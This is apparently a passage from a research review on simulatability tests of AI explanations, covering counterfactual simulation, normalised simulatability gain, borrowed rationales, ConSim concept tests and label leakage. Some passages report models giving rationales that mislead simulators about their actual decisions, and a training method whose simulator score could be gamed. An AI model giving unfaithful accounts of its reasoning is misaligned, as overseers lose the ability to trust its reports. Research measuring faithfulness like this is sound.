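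The test uses a different input because an explanation often reveals the answer it explains (label leakage). For the restaurant review, the counterfactual could be "We sat down at once and nobody bothered us, though the soup was cold". A simulator who knows only that the first review was negative might guess "negative" again. After reading the explanation "The service was slow", the simulator might switch to "positive", since nobody waited this time. If the classifier labels the new review positive, the explanation has helped. The simulator's guess is scored against the classifier's label, even if every human reader would disagree with that label.

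### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to free-form explanations but left out the third step. Its simulator is always given the explanation and can answer that the explanation implies nothing about the counterfactual. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find.

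Let C* be the set of counterfactuals for which the simulator can infer an answer. The two scores are

precision = share of the inputs in C* for which the inferred answer matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different inputs in C*

where α measures how similar two inputs are, for example by the words they share. Suppose a tester writes five new reviews, and "The service was slow" implies a label for four of them. If three of the four labels are right, precision is 0.75. If the average similarity between the four reviews is 0.3, generality is 0.7. The fifth review affects neither score. An explanation that rarely implies anything can therefore have perfect precision, and generality doesn't fully correct for this, because it measures how varied the four reviews are and not how many reviews the explanation covers.

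People disagree about what an explanation implies, so Chen and colleagues defined the task as entailment. Annotators judged whether the question, answer and explanation together implied an answer to the counterfactual, using their own common sense only where the explanation was silent. Annotators still agreed only moderately on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. Precision there was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Chains of thought were no more precise than post-hoc explanations overall. Precision was almost uncorrelated with people's plausibility ratings (0.012), which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument for keeping plausibility out of the measurement.

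The test can detect very bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. A precision of 80% is harder to interpret because there is no baseline. The models answered 75.9% of the StrategyQA questions correctly on average. If they did equally well on the counterfactuals, a simulator who knew the right answers would have matched their answers about 76% of the time without reading any explanation.

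### Simulatability gain and its normalised form

Comparing the third and fourth steps of the protocol provides the missing baseline:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

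NSG stands for Normalized Simulatability Gain. It is 1 if the explanation removes all the simulator's errors, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it does more harm than good. The same gain can produce different values:

| Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with it | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

In 100 predictions, the first simulator initially makes 20 errors and the second makes 40. Each then makes five fewer, which is a quarter of the first simulator's errors and an eighth of the second's.

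Normalising the gain can reverse a ranking. In the results of Mayne and colleagues, explanations by Qwen 3 4B had a gain of 7.44 points and those by Claude Opus 4.5 a gain of 7.38. But the simulators predicted Claude's answers better without explanations (74.0% compared with 69.3%), so Claude's NSG was 28.4% and Qwen's 24.2%. Which ranking to use depends on whether the reader wants to know how many more predictions will be right (raw gain) or what share of the possible improvement the explanations achieved (NSG).

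NSG also has an upper limit of 1 but no fixed lower limit. A fall in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70 gives an NSG of −0.5, while an equal fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives −2. A few datasets with high baselines can therefore dominate an average of NSG values.

A simulator may be unable to reach the maximum NSG, because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs is partly unpredictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an ideal simulator, which knows each model's most frequent answer, would have an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured values were 35.6% for Qwen and 34.9% for Gemma, which are 46% and 38% of their estimated ceilings.

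### Rationales from 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They converted rows from seven tabular datasets into short descriptions, such as of a patient with chest pain or an employee who might resign, and asked each model to choose between two answers and explain its choice. One dataset contained moral dilemmas in which a car must either swerve or drive on. The counterfactuals came from the same datasets and, except in the moral dilemmas, differed from the original in at most two properties. This gave 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 per dataset. Five language models served as simulators.

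Explanations from all 18 models helped. Gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and NSG from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the errors. NSG rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest NSG.

The results behind these averages varied widely between tasks. Across the models, NSG was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so its explanations made the simulators considerably worse.

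Some explanations misled every simulator. GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which driving on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. They call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it, and found rates between 5.8% and 15.1%, with the highest rates for the smallest models. The definition doesn't appear to require that any simulator would have been right without the explanation. If so, the rates include hard cases that the simulators would have got wrong anyway.

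### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation might help a simulator only because any sensible text about the case would. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family and excluded simulators related to the model that wrote the explanation.

| Family of the explained model | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with borrowed explanations | Difference in points |
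|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In all five families, simulators predicted a model's answers better from its own explanations than from those borrowed from other models, and none of the confidence intervals included zero. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short tenure, while Claude's cited low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. The two models disagreed about a counterfactual employee with more education and a longer tenure. All five simulators predicted correctly from the model's own explanation and wrongly from the borrowed one.

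The table also shows that borrowed explanations achieved 88–95% of the original NSG. A different model can therefore supply most of the information the score measures by explaining why it would have given the same answer.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge, noting that the advantage also appears in the Gemma 3 models, which have no hidden reasoning text to draw on. A simpler possibility is that associations learned in training influence both a model's answers and its explanations. If a model has learned that short tenure leads to resignations, its explanation of one answer will fit its other answers even if it had no access to how it reached the one it is explaining.

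The external models also had no access to the explained model's activations. They explained their own answers, and the tester attached those explanations to the explained model. An analyst who could see that model's active SAE features would have had evidence that the external models lacked. Mayne and colleagues compared rationales only with other rationales, so their result doesn't rank stated rationales against internal-feature explanations, although they write that external explanation methods cannot replicate the advantage from self-knowledge.

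### Verbalised attributions against rationales

Hong and Roth did compare two types of explanation on one scale. Their models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions about Wikipedia passages from the dataset SQuAD 2.0, or replied "NA" if the passage didn't contain the answer. Each of the 1,204 pairs consisted of two questions about the same passage, with the second as the counterfactual. The attributions came from MExGen, which changes parts of the passage and records the effect on the model's answer. GPT-5-mini was the simulator. The table gives the gain in exact matches with the model's answer, in percentage points:

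| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Top evidence rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top word in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Chains of thought did better than any input attribution, but quoting the top-attributed sentence did far better than the model's post-hoc explanation. The unit of attribution mattered more than its source, since a single word such as "Arthur" gave the simulator almost no information.

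Some of these differences can't be due to the information in the explanations. The third row contains the same sentence as the second and adds a word, yet the gain for Llama fell by almost half. An ideal reader could have ignored the extra word, so the score also reflects how GPT-5-mini reacts to the way an explanation is worded.

The choice of simulator also has a large effect. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini for the Llama explanations, the gain from the top sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the gain from chains of thought fell only from 24.0 to 17.9. Chains of thought still ranked higher, but their lead grew from 7 to 14 points.

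Another problem is that the simulator may not see the passage. The prompts that Hong and Roth print include both questions, the model's answer and, in the second round, the explanation, but not the passage. If these prompts are complete, the simulator has to guess how the model answered questions about a text it can't see, and a quoted sentence gives it part of that text. In one example, the top sentence states that Arthur Woolf invented a method in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. A simulator could use this sentence to answer a new question about 1804 without having learned anything about the model. GPT-4o-mini's rewritten version mentions only the patent, and lost details of this kind might be one reason why rewriting removed most of the gain.

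Randomly chosen sentences from the passage produced an average gain of 4.5 points for Llama, compared with 16.9 for the sentence that MExGen ranked first, so not just any sentence would do. But many unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 closely imitate answerable ones, so a sentence that is relevant to one question may well be relevant to the next. The random control therefore shows that MExGen finds useful sentences, without showing whether they help with understanding the model or only with answering the question.

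### Two tests of the ranking

Hong and Roth tried to find out where the gain from chains of thought came from by giving the simulator one model's chain and asking it to predict another model's answers. These are the exact-match gains:

| Model whose answers the simulator predicts | Chain by Llama | Chain by Mistral | Chain by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
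| Qwen | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

Each model's own chain was the most useful, but never by more than 5 points, and other models' chains produced 79–98% of the gain. On F1, which gives credit for partly matching answers, Mistral's chains predicted Qwen's answers slightly better than Qwen's own did (24.9 versus 24.0). Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information about the particular model. These results are close to those for borrowed explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study, although the task and simulators were different.

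The transfer test weakens the ranking in the first table. Chains of thought led top sentences by 7 to 9 points, but only 0.4 to 5 points of the chains' gain was specific to the model. Hong and Roth didn't transfer attributions between models. Top sentences may carry more information about the individual model, because MExGen runs experiments on that model. If they do, they could rank above chains of thought once the shared information is subtracted.

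In a second check, Hong and Roth replaced the simulator with two students, smaller language models that they trained to imitate the explained model. One student learned only from the model's answers, and the other also learned to reproduce its explanations. Both then answered new questions, given the passage but no explanation from the explained model. The score is the difference in how often the two students matched the explained model's answers.

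| Explanation used in training | Gain for Llama | Gain for Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Top sentence | −1.0 | 0.0 |

Top sentences, which came second with GPT-5-mini, did not help here. This would be expected if they had mainly supplied missing text, because the student already has the passage. For Mistral, post-hoc explanations also overtook chains of thought. However, the student test is also confounded, because practice in step-by-step reasoning can make a small model better at reading comprehension, and it will then agree more often with any competent model. The 15.3 points for Llama may partly reflect this improvement.

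### Human simulators

Language models are inexpensive simulators, but people are the usual audience for explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to variants of StrategyQA questions. With the explanations, accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An explanation that makes people much more certain but hardly more accurate could do harm, and simulatability gain doesn't measure the change in confidence.

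Participants also wrote down how they made their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. They helped little when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so one participant concluded that it would call police work dangerous and gave up a correct prediction.

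Two language models took a version of the same test, covering explanations by three models. The weaker simulator gained about 0.31 on average and the stronger one about 0.15, compared with 0.02 for humans. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The language models could decline to guess, and overall accuracy seems to count a declined guess as an error, because the weaker simulator scored only 0.405, below chance, on one set of yes/no questions without explanations. An explanation could then raise the score by making the simulator guess more often, even if its guesses were no better. The language model that Hong and Roth compared with people also matched only about 60% of people's individual predictions, where random yes/no guesses would match half.

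### What the simulator already knows

How much a simulator gains from explanations depends on how accurately it predicts without them. In Mayne and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B was right in 65.0% of cases without explanations and gained 11.9 points with them, while Gemini 3 Flash started at 79.4% and gained 4.8. NSG narrows this difference but doesn't remove it, with values of about 34% and 23%. The comparison is approximate because the two simulators did not predict the same number of pairs.

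Explanations can also improve a simulator's predictions by correcting a general bias that a better simulator wouldn't have. Without explanations, the simulators in that study predicted a change in 17–39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, the rate was 12–20%. Any text that defends the original answer might have this effect by leading the simulator to predict that the model will keep it. In the StrategyQA study, simulators tended instead to repeat the model's original answer, and explanations made them do so less often.

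*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) provides a stricter baseline. It gave GPT-4 ten similar questions, each with the explained model's probability of answering "yes", and asked it to predict that probability for a new question. In the explanation condition, the ten examples came with explanations but the new question did not, so GPT-4 had to extract a general pattern. The questions covered 12 safety-related topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring. Mills and colleagues chose questions with no objectively right answer to keep explanations from helping by teaching the subject. A good calculus lesson, for instance, would help a simulator predict a model that usually gets calculus questions right, even though it contains no information about the model.

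The score was the KL divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows as the two diverge. The four kinds of explanation tested were step-by-step rationales, attention weights, Integrated Gradients, and pairs of similar questions that the model answered differently. Averaged over the topics, none led to better predictions than the ten examples alone. On moral dilemmas, Integrated Gradients improved the score for one model from 0.12 to 0.10 and worsened it for the other from 0.08 to 0.09.

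These results are compatible with the positive ones from 2026. Mills and colleagues explained two models that are very weak by current standards, and their simulator had seen ten of the model's answers, whereas in the later tests it had seen one. Ten answers may reveal most of what a rationale would have revealed. The realistic baseline depends on the user, since someone who works with a model every day has seen thousands of its answers, while someone reading a single loan decision has seen one.

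Hiding the model's original answer from the baseline simulator can change which model seems to explain itself best. When Mayne and colleagues compared simulators that saw only the counterfactual with simulators that also saw the original answer and its explanation, Qwen3-0.6B had the highest NSG among the Qwen 3 models, whereas it had the lowest under the usual baseline. This small model gave nearly the same answer to every question, so a simulator that saw one answer could predict most of the others without the explanation.

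### Counterfactuals, wording and length

A rationale covers only some of the ways an input could change, so its score depends on which counterfactuals the tester chooses. Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that alter one concept at a time because these can't show whether an explanation captures how several factors interact. Random insertions and unrestricted edits by a language model may produce unnatural inputs. Very distant counterfactuals test whether the simulator shares the model's knowledge of the world, which the explanation isn't meant to cover. Taking real rows with at most two changes avoids most of these problems, but the limit of two is arbitrary, and Mayne and colleagues found that NSG for Qwen3-32B fell steadily as the limit rose from one to five.

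The kind of change matters as well as its size. On the breast cancer data, highly misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the counterfactual changed whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Changing the degree of malignancy had no such effect, although malignancy influenced the models' answers most. In the study with human simulators, adding background facts to the question gave a gain of 0.06, while questions written by GPT-3.5 gave a loss of 0.02. A tester could therefore raise or lower the average by changing the mix of counterfactuals.

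One can instead look for changes that are known to matter. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had a language model search for odd behaviour in responses to real user prompts and edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the editing model renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The simulator has to judge whether a given edit changes the behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" if the rate of the behaviour moves by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it moves by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues exclude edits that fall in between and effects that look unstable. This makes the correct answers more reliable than if they were based on a single response per question, but the score applies only to behaviour with a clear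 cause.

Mayne and colleagues varied the request for an explanation by addressing Qwen3-32B as a generic assistant, a professional or a specialist, and its NSG stayed between 26% and 30%, within the margin of error. Rewording the explanation itself had a large effect in Hong and Roth's SQuAD study, where most of the gain disappeared when GPT-4o-mini rewrote the top evidence more fluently.

Length alone doesn't explain the results either. In the SQuAD study, the rewritten attributions averaged 31 words and produced a gain of about 2 points, while the chains of thought averaged 31 to 36 words and produced a gain of about 22. The longest explanations, at about 45 words, combined a sentence with a word and did worse than the shorter ones that quoted only the sentence.

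"Chain of thought" can also refer to very different texts. In the SQuAD study it meant a sentence or two written before the answer, and it did much better than a post-hoc explanation. In the StrategyQA studies the two did about equally well. Mayne and colleagues compared the Qwen 3 models' full reasoning traces, which averaged 722 words, with the explanations written for users, which averaged 135 words and had the higher NSG. They suggest that the relevant points may be hard to find in the long traces, in which case a simulator that reads more thoroughly might reverse the result. The score therefore can't be used to determine whether reasons written before the answer are more faithful than reasons written after it.

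### Prediction and faithfulness

Mills and colleagues argue that an explanation that is both complete and completely faithful must make the model's behaviour predictable, so an explanation without predictive value can't be both. This assumes that the reader can use the explanation. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights describe it perfectly, but no human could predict anything from them. The argument also doesn't apply to an explanation that is faithful but incomplete. For example, "The review mentions a long wait" might correctly name one of five causes, but the simulator still couldn't predict the model's output on a new case if the other four causes decide it.

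The reverse inference, from predictive value to faithfulness, is weaker. Suppose the review classifier reacts to the word *nobody* and ignores waiting times, but explains itself with "The service was slow":

| New review | Simulator's prediction | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| "We waited ages and nobody came." | Negative | Negative |
| "They served us quickly and the soup was hot." | Positive | Positive |
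| "We waited ages but the staff were lovely." | Negative | Positive |
| "They served us quickly and nobody rushed us." | Positive | Negative |

A test with only the first two reviews would give the false rationale a perfect score. The last two show that it is false, because in them slow service and the word *nobody* do not occur together. Real data contain many reviews like the first two and few like the last two. Natural counterfactuals avoid strange inputs, but they also preserve the correlations that let a wrong explanation score well.

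Researchers interpret these scores differently. Mayne and colleagues call NSG a measure of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related answers. Hong and Roth say that the improved prediction in their study with human simulators doesn't show that the explanations are faithful accounts of the model's decisions. Hong and Roth's reading fits the evidence better, because much of the gain remains when the explanation comes from a different model. Subtracting the gain from another model's explanations would leave a smaller but more relevant number, between 2 and 4 points of NSG in Mayne and colleagues' main comparison. Even this remainder might reflect shared associations rather than access to the computation.

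The distinction matters more once developers train models to score well. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that samples several chains of thought for a question, scores each by whether a simulator can use it to predict the model's answer to a counterfactual, and trains the model towards the higher-scoring chains. Another language model rewrites some of the unfaithful chains to provide more good examples. The simulator's accuracy would rise if the chains became more accurate about the model, but also if the model's answers became more regular and so easier to predict from any chain.

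## Simulation tests that include internal features

Before a simulator can use internal features, someone has to select them and put them into words. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a procedure for this and uses it to compare ways of extracting concepts, including SAE features, from a classifier's activations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) adds input attributions and rationales, so that the same test scores all three types of explanation.

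### From activations to a prompt

ConSim explains text classifiers, such as a model that reads a short biography and predicts the person's profession. The tester splits the classifier at its second-to-last layer and extracts concepts from the activations there. Besides SAEs and ICA, Poché and colleagues tried non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which builds each activation only by adding parts. They also tried principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD), which compress the activations into as few directions as possible. As a baseline, they treated each neuron as a concept.

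The simplest way to name a concept is to list the five words that activate it most strongly. If the concept can have negative values, the list also includes the five words that activate it least. Another way is to have OpenAI's language model o1 propose labels with example sentences, and then to pick the label whose sentences activate the concept most. The word lists ranked higher than the o1 labels.

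The importance of a concept for one prediction is

φ(u) = u · ∂f/∂u

where u is the concept's strength and ∂f/∂u is how much the classifier's output changes with it. Suppose "complaint about delay" has a strength of 3 and a gradient of 0.5 in the restaurant review, and "contrast" has a strength of 2 and a gradient of 0.2. Their importances are 1.5 and 0.4, or 79% and 21% of the total if no other concept contributes. The prompt shows these shares as signs, with "++" for at least 30% and "+" for 5–30%. Minus signs mark concepts that count against the label, and the prompt omits concepts below 5%.

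A language model acts as the simulator and goes through three phases:

1. Introduction: The simulator reads a description of the task and the class names. It may also get an overview of the important concepts for each class.
2. Learning: It sees 20 texts with the classifier's labels, sometimes with the important concepts for each text.
3. Evaluation: It predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts, without any explanations of them.

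The score is the share of the 20 predictions that match the classifier's labels. An explanation of a new text would reveal its label. If the restaurant review came with "complaint about delay: ++", a simulator that had learned to associate this concept with "negative" could answer without reading the review. The *ConSim* documentation for Interpreto, a software library that implements the test, includes a prompt with such explanations but warns that it very probably leaks the predictions, so its result is only an upper bound on the real scores.

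The counterfactual tests of rationales used a modified version of the explained input. ConSim uses unrelated texts, so an explanation helps only if it conveys a pattern that holds across the dataset. For example, one of the printed prompts lists a concept for the class "dentist" with the words *dentistry*, *dentist*, *dental*, *tooth* and *teeth*, and another with *patel*, *bangalore*, *delhi*, *nagar* and *india*. A simulator can connect teeth with dentists without help, but it would probably not guess that the classifier counts Indian names and places as evidence for this profession. Knowing this might help it predict a mistake.

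### Votes instead of averages

Poché and colleagues ran tests with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator in 24,560 settings (an appendix gives 23,360), at a total cost of about $7. The settings covered four datasets and five classifiers, and varied the methods for extracting and naming concepts, the prompt and the random selection of texts. The classifier had mislabelled half of the 40 texts in each prompt, so a simulator could not do well just by knowing the right answers.

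Scores from different settings can't be compared with each other. For example, guessing between two classes is easier than guessing between ten. Poché and colleagues therefore compare two methods only where everything else is the same. Each such setting counts as a vote for the method with the higher score, and a tie counts as half a vote for each. The final ranking uses Copeland's rule from election theory, so a method's rank depends on how many rivals it beats or ties with overall.

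The invented scores below show how the result can differ from an average:

| Setting | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Tweets | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Biographies | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Method A wins two of the three votes, although method B has the higher average. Voting stops one setting with unusually large differences from deciding the ranking, but it ignores how large each win is. A method could come first by being slightly better in almost every setting, even though such small differences might not matter in practice.

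These are the ranks of the extraction methods, with 1 as the best:

| Method | All settings | Biographies | IMDB film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAE | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| ICA | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Single neurons | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| PCA | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| SVD | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

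NMF requires activations without negative values, so Poché and colleagues tested it only on two classifiers they had modified for this purpose. They think their results underestimate SAEs, because they didn't use the latest versions. In a smaller comparison with two Gemini 1.5 models as simulators, NMF came first again, while single neurons did about as well as SAE features.

PCA and SVD ranked below giving no explanation at all, so a bad explanation can apparently make simulation worse. On the IMDB reviews, only NMF ranked above no explanation. The simulation ranking of extraction methods tended to agree with measures of how well concepts preserve the classifier's activations and outputs, and methods with fewer or simpler concepts tended to rank higher. Poché and colleagues conclude that the test measures some trade-off between faithfulness and complexity, but they don't know exactly which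 one.

When the prompt showed the real class names, concepts made no clear difference to the scores. Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was labelling the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. So they also ran every test with anonymous class names, such as "Class_0" instead of "surgeon", and explanations then clearly improved the scores.

### Three types of explanation in one test

In the 2026 study, Poché and colleagues repeated this procedure with attributions and rationales added. They used six datasets of biographies (BIOS), film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes), news articles (AG News) and short texts that express emotions (Emotion and GoEmotions), and explained one existing classifier per dataset. BIOS and GoEmotions have 28 labels each, so the researchers used groups of three labels that the classifier tends to confuse, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. This gave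 ten tasks, four of them from BIOS.

Seven types of prompt contained different combinations of information:

| Prompt | Overview of concepts for each class | 20 examples with the classifier's labels | Explanation of each example | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | No | No | No | – |
| B2 | No | Yes | No | – |
| C1 | Yes | No | No | B1 |
| C2 | Yes | Yes | No | B2 |
| C3 | Yes | Yes | Concepts | B2 |
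| A | No | Yes | Word attributions | B2 |
| R | No | Yes | Rationale | B2 |

Every prompt also contained the task description and the class names. Poché and colleagues first compared several methods within each type of explanation and kept the best one of each type. SAE features led the other concept methods by 0.013–0.018. LIME led the other attribution methods by at most 0.004, which was not statistically significant.

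For each task, they drew 50 random sets of 40 texts and averaged the scores in groups of five sets. Each comparison with a baseline therefore rests on 100 pairs of scores, and each score on 100 predictions. The next table shows whether explanations changed the scores of the four simulators. "Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from the baseline:

| Simulator | C1 | C2 | C3 | A (LIME) | R (rationales) |
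|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Unclear |
| Gemma-4-12B | Higher | Unclear | Higher | Unclear | Unclear |
| Phi-4 | Higher | Higher | Higher | Unclear | Unclear |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unclear | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |

The first three simulators had average scores between 0.64 and 0.68 with every type of prompt. Adding concepts generally led to one to three more correct predictions per 100, though the gains varied widely between datasets. Llama did best with examples and no explanations. Poché and colleagues consider treating this result as a failure of the weakest simulator, but also take it as a reason to use several simulators and report each one's results.

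SAE features do slightly better, but the comparison favours them because every concept prompt included an overview of each class, while the attribution and rationale prompts explained only single examples. A tester could have compiled a similar overview from attributions by listing the words that most often count towards each class. In the original *ConSim* experiments, explaining single examples didn't help once the simulator had the overview, so the overview may account for most of the advantage.

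Prompt layout also affects scores. The new prompts placed each explanation next to its text, described importance in words such as "Highly supportive", and asked about one new text at a time. These changes significantly raised scores for eight of ten prompt types, including anonymised ones. The two layouts ranked the methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.87. Scores from different layouts, like scores from different datasets, are therefore not directly comparable, although a ranking may carry over.

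### High scores without an explanation

The B1 prompt contains nothing about the classifier except the names of its classes. Simulators nevertheless scored above 0.7 with it on several datasets.

This is surprising because half of the selected texts are ones the classifier got wrong. A simulator that always gave the correct label would match the classifier on the other half only and score 0.5. Suppose that 10 of the 20 test texts are errors. A score of 0.7 means 14 matches, and at most 10 of these can come from texts that the classifier got right. At least 4 must therefore come from the 10 errors, which is 40%. In general, if a is the simulator's agreement with the classifier's correct labels and b its agreement with the errors, then

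score = (a + b)/2, so b = 2 · 0.7 − a ≥ 0.4

because a can't exceed 1. If the simulator matched only 90% of the correct labels, it would have to match half of the errors.

The calculation assumes that each test set has equal numbers of correct labels and errors. According to Interpreto's documentation, the selection balances the 40 texts as a whole and then splits them at random, so one test set might contain 12 correct labels and 8 errors. In that case, 14 matches would require agreement on only 2 of the 8 errors, or 25%. Over 50 sets, such imbalances should roughly cancel out, so 40% is a reasonable minimum for the average but not for a single prompt.

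A simulator can share a classifier's errors without any information about the classifier. Suppose the customer who complained about the hour's wait gave the restaurant four stars, so the correct label is "positive". The classifier labels the review "negative", as most readers would. A simulator that also answers "negative" has correctly predicted the classifier's error just by reading the review. With only two classes, the simulator and classifier always match when both get the label wrong.

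On the IMDB reviews, the simulators rarely reproduced the classifier's errors. Their B1 predictions matched the correct labels more than 90% of the time. Whatever the prompt, their predictions matched the classifier's only 45–53% of the time, about the rate expected if they had simply labeled the reviews correctly. The explanations apparently did not reveal where the classifier goes wrong.

Poché and colleagues propose a shortcut hypothesis, according to which the simulators' predictions depend mainly on what they already know about the task, and explanations change them little. Several results support it:

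- Averaged over datasets and simulators, predictions from any two types of prompt agreed 77–90% of the time, even if one of them was B1.
- Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 gave the same answer in about 85% of cases.
- Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where the simulators had to separate labels such as anger and annoyance and did worse without help.
- An explicit instruction to reproduce the classifier's output, even when the simulator disagreed with it, generally lowered the scores.

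The SAE and SVD descriptions of the same classifier were very different, but both methods had an average score of 0.712 on dentists, physicians and surgeons. For "dentist", the main SAE feature had the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". The main SVD concept had the words "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" and counted against "dentist" and in favour of "physician".

This example is weaker evidence than it looks. The SAE description sounds better, but a simulator can already link teeth to dentists without it. The SVD description adds that academic words move the classifier from "dentist" towards "physician", which a simulator couldn't have predicted on its own. So there is no obvious reason why the SAE description should have scored higher. Equal scores may mean that the simulator used neither description, or that neither helped much with these texts.

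The other results leave the same doubt, since a small gain can mean either that the explanation contained little new information or that the simulator didn't use it. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the simulator didn't use the explanations. The similar pattern across all three types of explanation makes a common fault in the test more likely than three separate failures, but doesn't prove it.

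### An empty explanation that beats the others

Hiding the class names should prevent this shortcut. If the possible answers are Class_0, Class_1 and Class_2, knowing about dentists doesn't help the simulator until it works out which class dentists belong to. But an explanation can provide this information.

Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is the name of a class. If the classifier labels a text "surgeon", the explanation is the concept "surgeon", which gives no information about how the classifier works. But when the classes are anonymous, the overview links Class_0 to "surgeon", so the simulator can go back to labelling the texts itself.

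When the class names were visible, this empty explanation scored within 0.002 of no explanation. When they were hidden, it scored highest for every type of concept prompt. Averaged over those prompts, it beat no explanation by 0.138 and SAE features, the best real method, by 0.022. SAE features therefore beat no explanation by about 0.116, which is less than the gain from a list of class names. The advantage over no explanation was probably largest in the prompts without examples, where a simulator with no explanation could only guess which class was which.

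Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because a feature described as "D.D.S., teeth, board-certified" identifies the dentist class just as well. Such a description may also be accurate, since a classifier that recognises dentists probably reacts to these words. The test can't show how much of the gain comes from identifying the class and how much from learning about the classifier.

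The original ranking of extraction methods has the same weakness, since most of the visible differences between methods came from the anonymous prompts. NMF may have ranked first partly because its concepts resembled the class names. In the example prompt, the words for several of its concepts include a profession, such as *attorney*, *nurse* or *teacher*.

Label leakage was a known problem in tests of rationales. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used forward simulation, in which the simulator predicts a model's output from the input and the explanation of that same output. They pointed out that a simulator can succeed by guessing from the input alone or because the explanation restates the answer. To correct for guessing, they measure the simulatability gain. To correct for leakage, they check whether the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation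 alone and sort the explanations accordingly:

LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

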